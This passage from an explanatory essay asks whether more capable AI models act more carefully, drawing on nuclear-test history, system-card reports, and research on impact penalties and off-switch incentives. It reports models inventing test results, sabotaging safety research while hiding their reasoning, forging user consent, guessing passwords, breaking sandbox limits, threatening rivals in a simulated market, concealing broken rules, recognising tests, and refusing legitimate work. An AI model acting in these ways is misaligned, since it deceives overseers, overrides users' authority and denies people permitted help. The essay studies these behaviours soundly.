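
The method's weakness is that someone still has to guess the chance of disaster if the argument fails. The figure of one in 100 was invented, and the right one for a well-understood system might be a millionth of that. The formula also applies to the argument for leaving things alone. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg therefore give a good reason to distrust very small risk estimates, but no reason to think the danger is large.

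### Castle Bravo

Past predictions help show how often expert calculations fail, and the physicists' next large ones were less successful. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at the Los Alamos laboratory expected a yield of about 6 megatons, with a likely range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15.

The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which the designers knew would split when a neutron struck it and produce tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they expected to play almost no part. But a sufficiently fast neutron splits lithium-7 as well:

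lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium-4 + tritium + slower neutron

The reaction provided extra tritium and left a neutron that could cause more reactions. The extra fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel.

The laboratory had measured how lithium reacts, but Harold Agnew, a physicist who worked on the device, told the historian Richard Rhodes that the measuring technique had missed this reaction entirely. More computing would not have revealed it, because every calculation started from the same incomplete measurements. The laboratory did not know they were incomplete, and the likely range of 4 to 8 megatons made no allowance for the missing reaction.

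Other predictions in the same series of tests were also wrong, some too low and some too high. Before Bravo, the designers had expected about 4 megatons from a device called Romeo, which also contained a large share of lithium-7, but it produced 11. They expected about 1 megaton from Koon, which produced 0.11.

Bravo's fallout reached more than 200 people on nearby atolls and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the declared danger zone. One of the crew died within months. The fallout reached them partly because of the size of the explosion and partly because the commanders went ahead after forecasts in the hours before the test showed the winds turning less favourable.

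The commanders had thousands of people and a crowded schedule waiting on their decision. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb with lithium fuel the previous August, while the first full-scale American hydrogen device had been the size of a small building and useless as a weapon. The commanders knowingly accepted the danger from the wind but had not recognized the danger from lithium-7, so the test involved both a gamble and overconfidence.

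### Starfish Prime

In July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. This time, astronomers had protested beforehand that the explosion might disturb the Van Allen belts, the zones of charged particles that the Earth's magnetic field holds in place. Government advisers looked into it and predicted that the effects would be small and brief. President Kennedy told reporters that James Van Allen, who had discovered the belts, expected no harm to them.

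The explosion put many more fast electrons into the space around the Earth than the advisers had predicted, and some remained for years. Over the following months, radiation damage disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit, including Ariel 1, Britain's first. Telstar, an early communications satellite, went up the day after the test and failed within a year, though Soviet tests that autumn added to its exposure. The electromagnetic pulse was also stronger than expected and put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away.

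The advisers had small-scale tests to rely on. In 1958 the United States had exploded three bombs of less than 2 kilotons each at high altitude and observed the thin belts of electrons they created. Starfish Prime was roughly 800 times as powerful as any of these. The early tests showed the effect but were a poor guide to its size and duration at the new scale. A basin trial of the alga could mislead in the same way, by showing that the cells use up oxygen but not how long a whole sea would take to recover.

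Again, the pressure to proceed came from rivalry. The Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, and American commanders wanted to know how nuclear explosions in space would affect missiles, radar and communications. Negotiations for a test ban also meant they might soon lose the chance to test.

The damage appeared quickly enough to influence what the government did next. It cancelled Urraca, another test in the series, planned for an altitude of about 1,300 km, partly because of the danger to satellites. Engineers also began to design satellites to withstand more radiation. They could learn from this mistake because the electrons eventually dispersed and the satellites were replaceable.

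## Are more capable AI models more careful?

Whether greater capability brings greater care is easier to test in AI models than in people, because developers release more capable models every few months and can put each through the same situation many times. Nobody can rerun the Castle Bravo nuclear test with better physicists. Nearly all the evidence from AI models concerns software, though, and most of it comes from the companies that build them. The tests involve files, servers and simulated businesses, and none of them put a model in charge of a sea or an industrial plant.

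A careful model has to recognise what it doesn't know and act accordingly. A model might know how shaky a forecast is and go ahead anyway, or it might be poor at judging its own forecasts but have a firm habit of testing first.

### Measuring what a model knows about its limits

To measure calibration, testers group a model's answers by how confident it was and compare that confidence with how often it was right:

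calibration error = Σ share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 70 per cent of them right. It gives the other half with 60 per cent confidence and gets 60 per cent right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

A low calibration error doesn't show that a model can predict individual outcomes well. If one sea in ten would die after a release of the alga, a system that gives every sea a 10 per cent chance of dying is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't identify which seas would die.

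Testers mark each response as right, wrong or an abstention, meaning the model declined to answer. They often report a net score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This score can rise while a model gets worse at admitting ignorance, as in this invented example with 100 questions.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong | 20 | 30 |
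| Abstained | 40 | 10 |
| Net score | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Abstained when it lacked the right answer | 40 times in 60 | 10 times in 40 |

The newer model has a higher net score because it answers more questions correctly. But when it doesn't have the right answer, it indicates this only a quarter of the time, compared with two-thirds of the time for the older model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The article *Behold Mythos!* reports that the model came first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but only 15th on a measure of how often a model admits ignorance instead of answering wrongly.

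The net score also gives the harm from a wrong answer the same weight as the benefit from a right one, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half. In the earlier example, a healthy sea was worth 100 and a dead one lost 500, so releasing the alga untested beats leaving the sea alone only if the chance of a healthy sea is above five in six. A model that had learned to maximise its net score on a quiz would be too willing to release the alga.

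### Do better models admit ignorance more often?

Early evidence suggested that more capable AI models were not more careful. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after its initial training on text, but that the further training that turned it into an assistant made the match worse.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) found that larger and more heavily trained models avoided fewer questions than their predecessors. These models often gave a plausible wrong answer instead, and people checking the answers frequently missed the errors. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no known answer, left out necessary information or rested on a false premise. It found that larger models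 were little better at declining to answer, and that training models to reason at length made them abstain 24 per cent less on average.

Those models are now old, and developers have made honesty about ignorance a training goal. Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each major model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, reports that the model had the highest net scores of any Claude model so far on three sets of obscure questions. Anthropic takes this as a sign of better calibration, but greater knowledge alone could have raised the scores.

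A different test is more convincing, because knowing more facts doesn't help with it. Anthropic asked models to run a program or read a file without giving them a tool to do it, or referred to an attachment that wasn't there. Earlier models often made up the output of a tool they didn't have. Mythos Preview consistently said it lacked the tool, and it made things up least often, both when a tool was missing and when information was missing. The comparison is unfair to Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, because Anthropic chose prompts on which that model tended to fail.

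The trend towards admitting ignorance has not been steady since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos has fewer restrictions. On AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower than that of Mythos 5, a difference within the margin of error, and higher than those of all other Claude models.

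The newer model's extra right and wrong answers roughly cancelled out, so it probably had close to even odds on the questions that only it attempted. Attempting them makes almost no difference to its score on the quiz. With the stakes of the alga example, each extra right answer would gain 100 and each extra wrong one would lose 500.

Models can also register their ignorance internally without reporting it. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two strategies. It claimed that one had won decisively in its test runs, but it had run no tests and had no way to run any. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences, and the translation described the claim as an invented experiment. Such translations may be inaccurate, but if this one is right, the model reported a result despite known ignorance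 in the sense used here.

Anthropic released a successor in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the new system card as calling the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" in biology work. Biology is the field closest to the alga, and a system that misjudges what is new might also misjudge when to ask for help.

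### A destructive shortcut under pressure

Anthropic built a test for Mythos Preview that resembles the choice between releasing the alga and running a trial. The model takes over a task already under way and has to finish it. The task is hard to complete without side effects, time is short, and there is no human to ask. An unauthorised destructive step would solve the problem. A second AI model simulates the computer's responses, so the model being tested cannot damage anything real.

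The model passes if it investigates the problem and looks for a safe solution without taking destructive or highly risky steps. It fails if it is destructive, or if it is ineffective, meaning that it gives up without checking whether a safe solution exists. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3 per cent of runs and ineffective in another 0.5 per cent.

Counting ineffective runs matters because a model could avoid all destruction by refusing every task. Mythos Preview had the lowest rates of both destructive and ineffective runs among the models compared, which included Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and an early version of Mythos Preview. Its lower rate of destruction was therefore not the result of giving up more often. In other tests it was sometimes overcautious, for example refusing to write marketing copy for a legitimate financial product and declining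 to discuss published research on viruses.

Deleting another user's data is recognisably destructive, so the test mainly measures whether a model avoids harm it can recognise. Nothing about the alga, by contrast, identifies it as deadly. A model could score perfectly on this test and still release the alga if its world-model predicted that grazers would control it.

Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on real sessions in which its own staff had used a model for coding and the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or stopping other people's jobs. It cut each session off just before the destructive step and had each model choose what to do next. It used sessions from both models because a model may behave oddly when it continues another model's work.

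Mythos Preview chose a destructive step less often in both sets of sessions, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the sessions. Each model did so in fewer than half of its attempts, although every session had originally gone wrong at that point. This suggests that many destructive actions depend partly on chance, as with the system described earlier that orders the basin trial in most runs and releases the alga in the rest.

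A researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. The model shut down every similar evaluation anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful about this. Anthropic calls such behaviour reckless, by which it means ignoring an obvious or stated safety limit. It makes no general claim about how the model judged the risk, so the label could apply either to a model that knowingly took a risk or to one that was overconfident that its action was safe.

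### Competitive and half-finished tasks

Results were worse when the objective encouraged harm to others. Andon Labs, an outside tester, had an earlier version of Mythos Preview compete against Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a simulated market, where each model ran a vending machine business. Andon Labs told each model to maximise its profits relative to the others, and only the most profitable agent would keep operating after a year.

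Andon Labs found the newer model substantially more aggressive than its two rivals. It turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate delivery it had not been billed for. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had already been more aggressive than earlier Claude models.

This behavior wasn't clumsy, since gaining control of a rival's supplies takes planning. The model pursued its objective and gave little weight to the other businesses. The threat of shutdown also gave it a reason to secure its position. Andon Labs didn't test the final version, which Anthropic found somewhat better on related measures of character, so the result may not describe the model Anthropic shared with its partners.

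Other outside testers gave each model a record in which it appeared to have started undermining AI safety research, to see whether it would continue. One version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12 per cent of cases and a later version in 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its visible output did not match its reasoning in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 and 8 per cent for the older models.

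No version started such sabotage without the prepared record, and a model may never meet that situation in real use. But long projects require a system to reconsider what it has already begun. If the carbon programme were careful and discovered that an earlier version of itself had opened the release valve, it would close the valve and tell someone.

### Where the trend reverses

Anthropic compares its models through a broad audit of their behaviour. The September 2026 version has about 4,100 sessions per model. One AI model plays the user and sets up situations, and another scores the responses. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on which situations the audit includes.

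Several results fit the claim that more capable models behave better. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 by most measures and similarly to Mythos Preview. It also reported that Sonnet 5, which is less capable than the recent Opus and Mythos models, behaved better than its predecessor but not as well as those models.

The series then reverses twice. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview in overall alignment and said it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5, but Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic described as its most capable model, did slightly worse than Opus 5.

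The second reversal was uneven. Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit limits less often than earlier models did. But it went along more readily with people who claimed an authority it couldn't verify, and it was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to act without required human approval. In one internal session, a deletion needed the user's explicit consent, and the model supplied a statement of consent that the user had never made. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it monitored.

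Later models again did better on at least one measure. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, and most of the tasks had no solution within the permitted limits. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used resources outside those limits in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1 per cent, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

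These rates match ability only loosely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model equals or surpasses Mythos 5.1 on many tests of ability, but that difference is too small to make greater intelligence a likely explanation for a sixfold fall in overstepping. Release date predicts the rates better than ability does.

OpenAI has published much less to compare. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz judged that model's alignment to be similar to that of earlier OpenAI models, with a small additional risk because it was better at acting on its own. On that reading, greater ability made the model neither more nor less careful.

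Events outside the tests were less reassuring than the falling rates. Anthropic and other developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had gone beyond the limits of tests and breached outside organisations, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

### Better judgement, better training or better test-taking?

Greater discernment could explain the improvements. A more capable model can recognize that stopping one job will stop others too, and it is more likely to find a safe solution before it gives up. This would explain why Mythos Preview was both less destructive and more effective than earlier models, and why Sonnet 5 lagged behind the more capable models in its family.

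Poor discernment doesn't explain all the failures. In a few cases, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic found patterns in the models' internal activity associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, and concluded that those versions represented their actions as deceptive. A better understanding of the rule would not have helped, because the model already represented the rule and broke it to finish the task.

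Training aimed directly at the behaviour is at least as good an explanation. The severe incidents with Mythos Preview all involved early versions, which predated what Anthropic calls some of its most effective training changes. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake, but Anthropic did not see it repeat the severe misbehaviour. Two versions of one model are probably closer in ability than two separate models, so this difference between the early and final versions is some of the best evidence that training matters independently of ability.

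Training can also teach a model to be less careful. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some tasks gave the model a login screen but no password, which rewarded it for getting past the screen without permission. Anthropic then tested models on login screens that had not appeared in training. Every released model it tested tried to guess a password in every run, and Mythos 5.1 took more drastic steps in about a fifth of its runs.

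A review found that about half of the training environments in which models operated a computer screen either rewarded such shortcuts or left them available. Anthropic missed this partly because it checked the environments with older, weaker models that couldn't find the shortcuts. Greater ability gave the newer models harmful options that the earlier ones lacked, as the incompetence gap would predict.

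Anthropic removed those environments from later training runs and added tasks that discourage the behaviour. Mythos 5.2 came about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1 and overstepped about a seventh as often. The timing is consistent with the training changes having caused the drop, though the models may differ in other ways that also affect the rate.

Models may also seem more careful because they recognise tests and behave better in them. When outside testers asked models to tell real work from imitations of it, an early version of Mythos Preview was right 78 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 was right 76 per cent of the time. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic thinks this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

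A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. During one long simulated conversation, Mythos 5.1 responded well to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. Nobody mentioned testing, but Anthropic's translation of the model's internal activity described the conversation as an exercise that someone would grade.

Recognising a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. Anthropic found cases in which a model represented its surroundings as fake and took an unauthorised action when it had the chance. Anthropic now measures how often models do serious harm after concluding that their situation isn't real. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did this much less often than Mythos 5. If the carbon programme mistook the real sea for a simulation, it might release the alga to see what would happen.

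Test awareness therefore means the true rates could be higher or lower than the measured ones. Records of real use are less affected by it, but a monitor detects only what it was designed to recognise. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught the recent incidents. Its audit also has limited coverage of very long tasks and groups of cooperating models, and managing a sea would probably involve both.

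The improvement may still be real, since the resampled coding sessions came from real work and also favoured the more capable model. But much of it seems to depend on developers noticing a particular kind of carelessness and training against it. They can do this for deleted files, because the damage appears at once and they can usually rerun the task. They have little to train on when a mistake takes five years to appear.

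### The experienced mountain guide

Anthropic's statements about Mythos Preview appear to contradict each other. The company called the model its best-aligned release by a significant margin, but also said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

Anthropic compares this to mountain guiding. A careful, experienced guide makes fewer mistakes than a careless novice but may put clients in more danger, because clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to more dangerous places.

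The arithmetic is simple:

expected harm = number of tasks × failures per task × harm per failure

In a hypothetical example, an older model does 1,000 tasks and is destructive in 2 per cent of them, wasting a day's work each time, or 20 days in total. A newer model is destructive in only 0.3 per cent of its tasks, but people give it 20,000 larger ones, and each failure wastes five days. It fails 60 times and wastes 300 days, which is 15 times the older model's total, even though its failure rate is less than a sixth as high.

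Anthropic gives three reasons to expect something like this. A more capable model can do more harm when it misunderstands a request or pursues the wrong aim. It often solves problems in ways that are harder to follow. And because it usually does well, people give it more freedom and watch it less closely. Anthropic's staff gave early versions of Mythos Preview more freedom and less oversight in this way, and they recorded a few dozen significant incidents. Anthropic attributes the increase in incidents mainly to wider use, and to a lesser extent to slightly worse behaviour in those versions.

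Its overall risk ratings have also risen. In April 2026, it rated the risk from misaligned models as very low, but higher than for earlier models. By September it had raised the rating for catastrophic harm from very low to low because the recent incidents had left it less certain, even though Mythos 5.1 had done better than Mythos 5 in the audit.

The comparison holds only if the clients attempt the harder climb because they have an experienced guide. If they would have attempted it anyway, the guide makes them safer. A better model likewise reduces harm on any task that people would otherwise have given to a worse one. If people kept the newer model on the older model's tasks, the total damage would fall along with the rate. Greater ability raises the total only if people respond by extending the model's reach, or if the model extends its own reach.

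Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic designed Fable 5.2 to handle long-running projects and coordinate more than 1,000 AI agents at a time. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so a single misunderstanding could lead many of them to make the same mistake at once.

A failure rate that is excellent for work on files may still be too high for permanent changes. If the carbon programme faced 100 separate decisions about releasing organisms, with a 0.3 per cent chance of taking a destructive shortcut in each, it would have about a 26 per cent chance of taking at least one. Anthropic urged the first outside users of Mythos Preview not to deploy it where reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse.

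## Can a system be designed to limit its effects on what it does not understand?

Training against carelessness works best on the kinds developers have already noticed. A designer can also restrict what a system may do when its predictions are poor. Engineers have done this for years in the cooling systems of large buildings, where AI adjusts pumps, fans and chillers every few minutes.

### Cooling a data centre

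In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that advised data-centre operators on how to use less energy for cooling. The operators found that carrying out the advice took a lot of work, and asked whether the system could do it itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that controlled the cooling directly.

Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discards any combination in which it has low confidence, checks the others against the operators' limits, and sends the best one to the site, where a separate controller checks it again. If the system breaks a limit, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state, and the operators can return to the old rule-based controls at any time.

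The energy saving grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. Gamble and Gao deliberately kept the system within a narrow range of settings, which gave up some of the possible saving. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the earlier advisory version saved about 40 per cent, but the 30 and 40 per cent figures may not cover the same sites.

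Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a later version discarded doubtful actions. Like the offline agents discussed earlier, it treated disagreement among several neural networks as uncertainty. From about 100,000 candidate actions, it kept those for which

predicted reading + α × disagreement ≤ limit

Suppose the chilled water must not get warmer than 7 °C, and α is 1. The system keeps an action predicted to give 6.5 °C with a disagreement of 0.3 °C, because the sum is 6.8 °C. It discards one predicted to give 6.3 °C with a disagreement of 0.9 °C, because the sum is 7.2 °C. The system usually chose whichever remaining action had the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar allowance for disagreement. It occasionally favoured an action with uncertain predictions in order to learn, but only among those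 that had passed the filter.

In three-month trials, the system used about 9 per cent less energy than the existing controls at a university and 13 per cent less in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. It had to obey 59 limits on its settings and 24 on later sensor readings. It could guarantee only the limits on its settings, because meeting the sensor limits depended on predictions. It met the sensor limits about as often as the existing controls did.

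Such a filter can fail if the networks share a fault. The old controls had rarely varied their settings, so a network trained on their records could predict energy use from the weather and the demand for cooling while ignoring the settings. Its predictions looked accurate, but it had learned nothing about how changing the settings would affect energy use. Networks with this fault might still have agreed with one another. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected.

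This kind of caution is practical in the plant because the plant has a known safe fallback, it responds quickly, and the controller can choose only from a short list of settings. Luo and colleagues left out the order in which the chillers start because its effects took weeks to appear. The carbon programme would have to leave out the alga for the same reason.

### Why few plants have followed

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the 2022 work as two field experiments, not a broad rollout. Learned controllers remain rare in the process industries, which *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) attributes to the lack of an accepted way to certify them. It proposes a test that limits the chance of approving an unsafe controller, with conventional controls as the fallback.

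*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a trial that shows why certification is difficult. In a 90-day simulation, a learned controller ran an industrial energy system for 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the existing rules. In three days on the real plant, it cost 8.6 cents, compared with 8.3 for the rules, and was much worse at keeping the supply at the required level. Three days is too short to settle which controller is cheaper, but the learned controller's advantage in simulation did not appear in the plant trial, even though the engineers had calibrated the simulation to the plant.

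*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a power-network design that hands control to a conventional optimiser when the learned controller's uncertainty passes a threshold. The designers choose the threshold using a separate set of network states, so that the handover covers a given share of the states in which the learned controller does badly. That share is a poor guide to how well the handover covers kinds of fault that the set doesn't contain.

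### A penalty for large effects

Cooling engineers can write down 83 limits because they know what can go wrong. An impact measure is a more general safeguard that penalizes an agent according to how much its actions change the world or what can be achieved in it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli argue in *Conservative Agency* (2019) that an action that makes one goal harder to achieve usually makes many others harder too. Breaking a machine, for instance, hinders every task that needs it. An agent that stays able to pursue a variety of other goals will therefore probably be able to pursue the right one once its designers have corrected its objective.

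Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(act) be the most that the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking an action, and Qᵢ(nothing) the most after doing nothing for one step. Then

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(act) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

adjusted reward = reward − λ × penalty ÷ Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

The number λ sets how strongly the agent avoids large effects.

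Relative reachability, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compares the states of the world that the agent could still bring about. If reach is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get to a state,

penalty = average over all states of max(reach after nothing − reach after act, 0)

Both papers use a grid-world, a simple simulation on squares, in which a crate blocks the agent's way to a goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the crate into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it sideways. In a simplified version, the crate can stand on five squares, including the corner, and the agent has one auxiliary goal for each square. The agent scores 1 for reaching the main goal by the short route and 0.99 by the long one.

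The agent can still achieve all five auxiliary goals if it does nothing or pushes the crate sideways. If it pushes the crate into the corner, it loses four of the five, so the scaled penalty is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. With λ at 0.67, the short route is worth 1 − 0.67 × 0.8, or about 0.46, and the agent takes the long one. With λ at 0.01, the short route is worth 0.992, so the agent takes it and pushes the crate into the corner. Relative reachability gives the same penalty of 0.8.

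The two measures differ when an action increases what the agent can do. Suppose the agent's operators are about to switch it off. Once off, it can achieve none of the five goals, but if it disables the switch, it can achieve them all. Attainable utility preservation penalises this gain of five achievable goals, while relative reachability penalises only losses, so it adds no penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five grid-worlds, and the full version of their method behaved as intended in all of them. In the crate world, five randomly chosen auxiliary goals were enough. But when the penalty weight λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the run, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the penalty was larger than the reward.

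### Compared with what?

An impact measure needs a baseline against which to compare the agent's effects. With the obvious baseline, the world as it was at the start, the measure also penalises changes that the agent didn't cause. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a diner, and an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt so that nobody can eat it. A carbon programme with this baseline might similarly stop people from fishing.

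A second choice is to compare the world with how it would now be if the agent had never acted. In another grid-world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, and so an intact vase counts as a difference.

Both papers therefore compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. This removes the reason to put the vase back, but it can miss delayed effects. Suppose a system will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With later rewards discounted by 0.4 per cent a step, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the system could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty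 is only 1, although the choice is between running indefinitely and stopping almost at once.

To detect delayed effects, the system can simulate doing nothing for several more steps after each option and compare the results. Turner and colleagues simulated up to the ninth step. If each step were a week, a system using that limit would assign no penalty to an alga that kills the sea after a year. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones.

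### Harm that the penalty misses

The agent calculates the penalty with its own world-model, however far ahead it looks. If that model doesn't contain the toxin-producing bacterium, the agent predicts little effect on any auxiliary goal, and the penalty is small. Impact measures give weight to things that the objective leaves out, so they help with indifference, but they help much less when the agent doesn't recognise its own ignorance.

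Many small steps can also add up. Suppose the sea dies once it has received 500 litres of the alga. An agent that releases one litre a day, and can predict this, faces almost no penalty for the first 499 litres and a very large one for the next, so it stops. But if 1,000 separate agents each release one litre on the same day, each compares its litre with a world in which the other 999 release theirs. The sea dies in that world anyway, so every agent's penalty is zero. Preventing this requires a limit on the whole group and someone to enforce it.

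Even a single agent has no limit on its total effect. If every litre earns 0.02 and carries a penalty of 0.01, the agent gains 0.01 from each litre and has no reason to stop. A designer could add a fixed budget for total impact, but would then have to decide how much change to the sea is too much, which is close to the judgement the method was meant to avoid.

### Beyond grid-worlds

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, judged the early results promising for some kinds of side effect but found important problems unsolved. One practical problem is that an agent has to know the best it could do on every auxiliary goal, which is feasible on a small grid but not in an environment as large as a sea.

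In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace those values with scores from a panel of weaker language models and adjust the penalty after each outcome. In text-based games, this kept violations close to a chosen rate. They warn that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. It also relies on learning from failures, and the first failure in a sea may leave no chance to apply what was learned.

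Other researchers label actions directly. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into those that change nothing, those that can be exactly undone, those that the agent can only compensate for, and those that nothing can compensate for. No agent, however clever, can fully reverse an action of the last two kinds, so the only remedies are to redesign the tools or postpone the irreversible steps. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a common format for such labels, but people still have to judge which label fits. That is easy for opening a release valve, but hard for an action that seems reversible and has an unknown permanent effect.

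Current models need such safeguards even for office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of runs, the model made a change that the user hadn't authorised. When the request was ambiguous, such as to forward an email when two had the same subject, the models acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of runs, although they had been instructed to ask. The test measured whether the models had permission for their changes, not whether the changes did harm, and the developers of several of these models have since released stronger ones.

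A model could make fewer unauthorised changes without completing fewer tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 88.1 per cent of the tasks and made unauthorised changes in 7.5 per cent of runs. DeepSeek V3.2 completed 87.6 per cent of the tasks but made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent of runs.

However, clumsy training in restraint can do a lot of damage. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) found in *Small agents should know what their tools do* that examples of refusals in widely used training data taught a small model to stop using its tools. Its accuracy on one standard test fell from 88.0 to 31.4 per cent, and removing those examples brought it back to 84.8. They also trained small models to ask for confirmation before irreversible actions, but the habit carried over only partly to tools the models hadn't seen before, which is where an agent needs it most.

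### A system that is unsure of its objective

An impact measure adds a penalty to an unchanged objective. Another group of designs makes the system uncertain about what its objective should be. In inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the system treats the objective its designers wrote as evidence of what they want. That evidence is good only for situations they had in mind. If they wrote the carbon programme's objective for ponds with no fish, the fact that they left fish out doesn't show that they don't care about a fishery. A system that also avoids risk would then stay out of seas with fisheries, or ask first.

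The off-switch game, from the same group and year, shows why such a system might let people stop it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. If U is the value of the action to people, and the person judges it correctly,

value of deciding alone = max(expected U, 0)

value of asking = expected value of max(U, 0)

Asking first is never worth less than acting without asking. Suppose the programme knows that the alga will end the fishery but is unsure how much people would mind. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the release is worth 60 to them and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −140. Releasing the alga without asking is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 140, or 20. Asking is worth 0.8 × 60, or 48, because people would forbid the release if it were worth −140 to them. Asking serves the same purpose as the earlier basin trial, except that the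 uncertainty is now about what people value.

The system has less reason to defer to people as it learns more about what they want. If it becomes 99 per cent sure that people wouldn't mind, releasing the alga is worth 58 and asking is worth 59.4. The advantage of asking is then only 1.4, down from 28 at 80 per cent, and human error can easily cancel it. At 80 per cent, the system should still ask a person who gives the wrong answer up to 37 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent it should ignore anyone who is wrong more than about 2.3 per cent of the time.

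That would be fine if the 99 per cent were justified. But a system with a mistaken idea of what people value can become just as confident, and it will treat their objections as errors. Turner and colleagues note Carey's finding that a related design depends on a correct model of human values. Yudkowsky has added that even if some uncertainty remains, it may not help. A system that expects to learn nothing more from people's answers has no reason to wait for them, however unsure it is.

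These designs also address only uncertainty about what people value, not mistakes about how the physical world works. A system can be uncertain how much people would mind a dead sea only if its world-model predicts that the sea might die. If it wrongly expects the grazers to control the alga, it may still ask for permission, but it will describe the release as harmless, and people will decide on that basis.

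### Humble, cautious and multilateral

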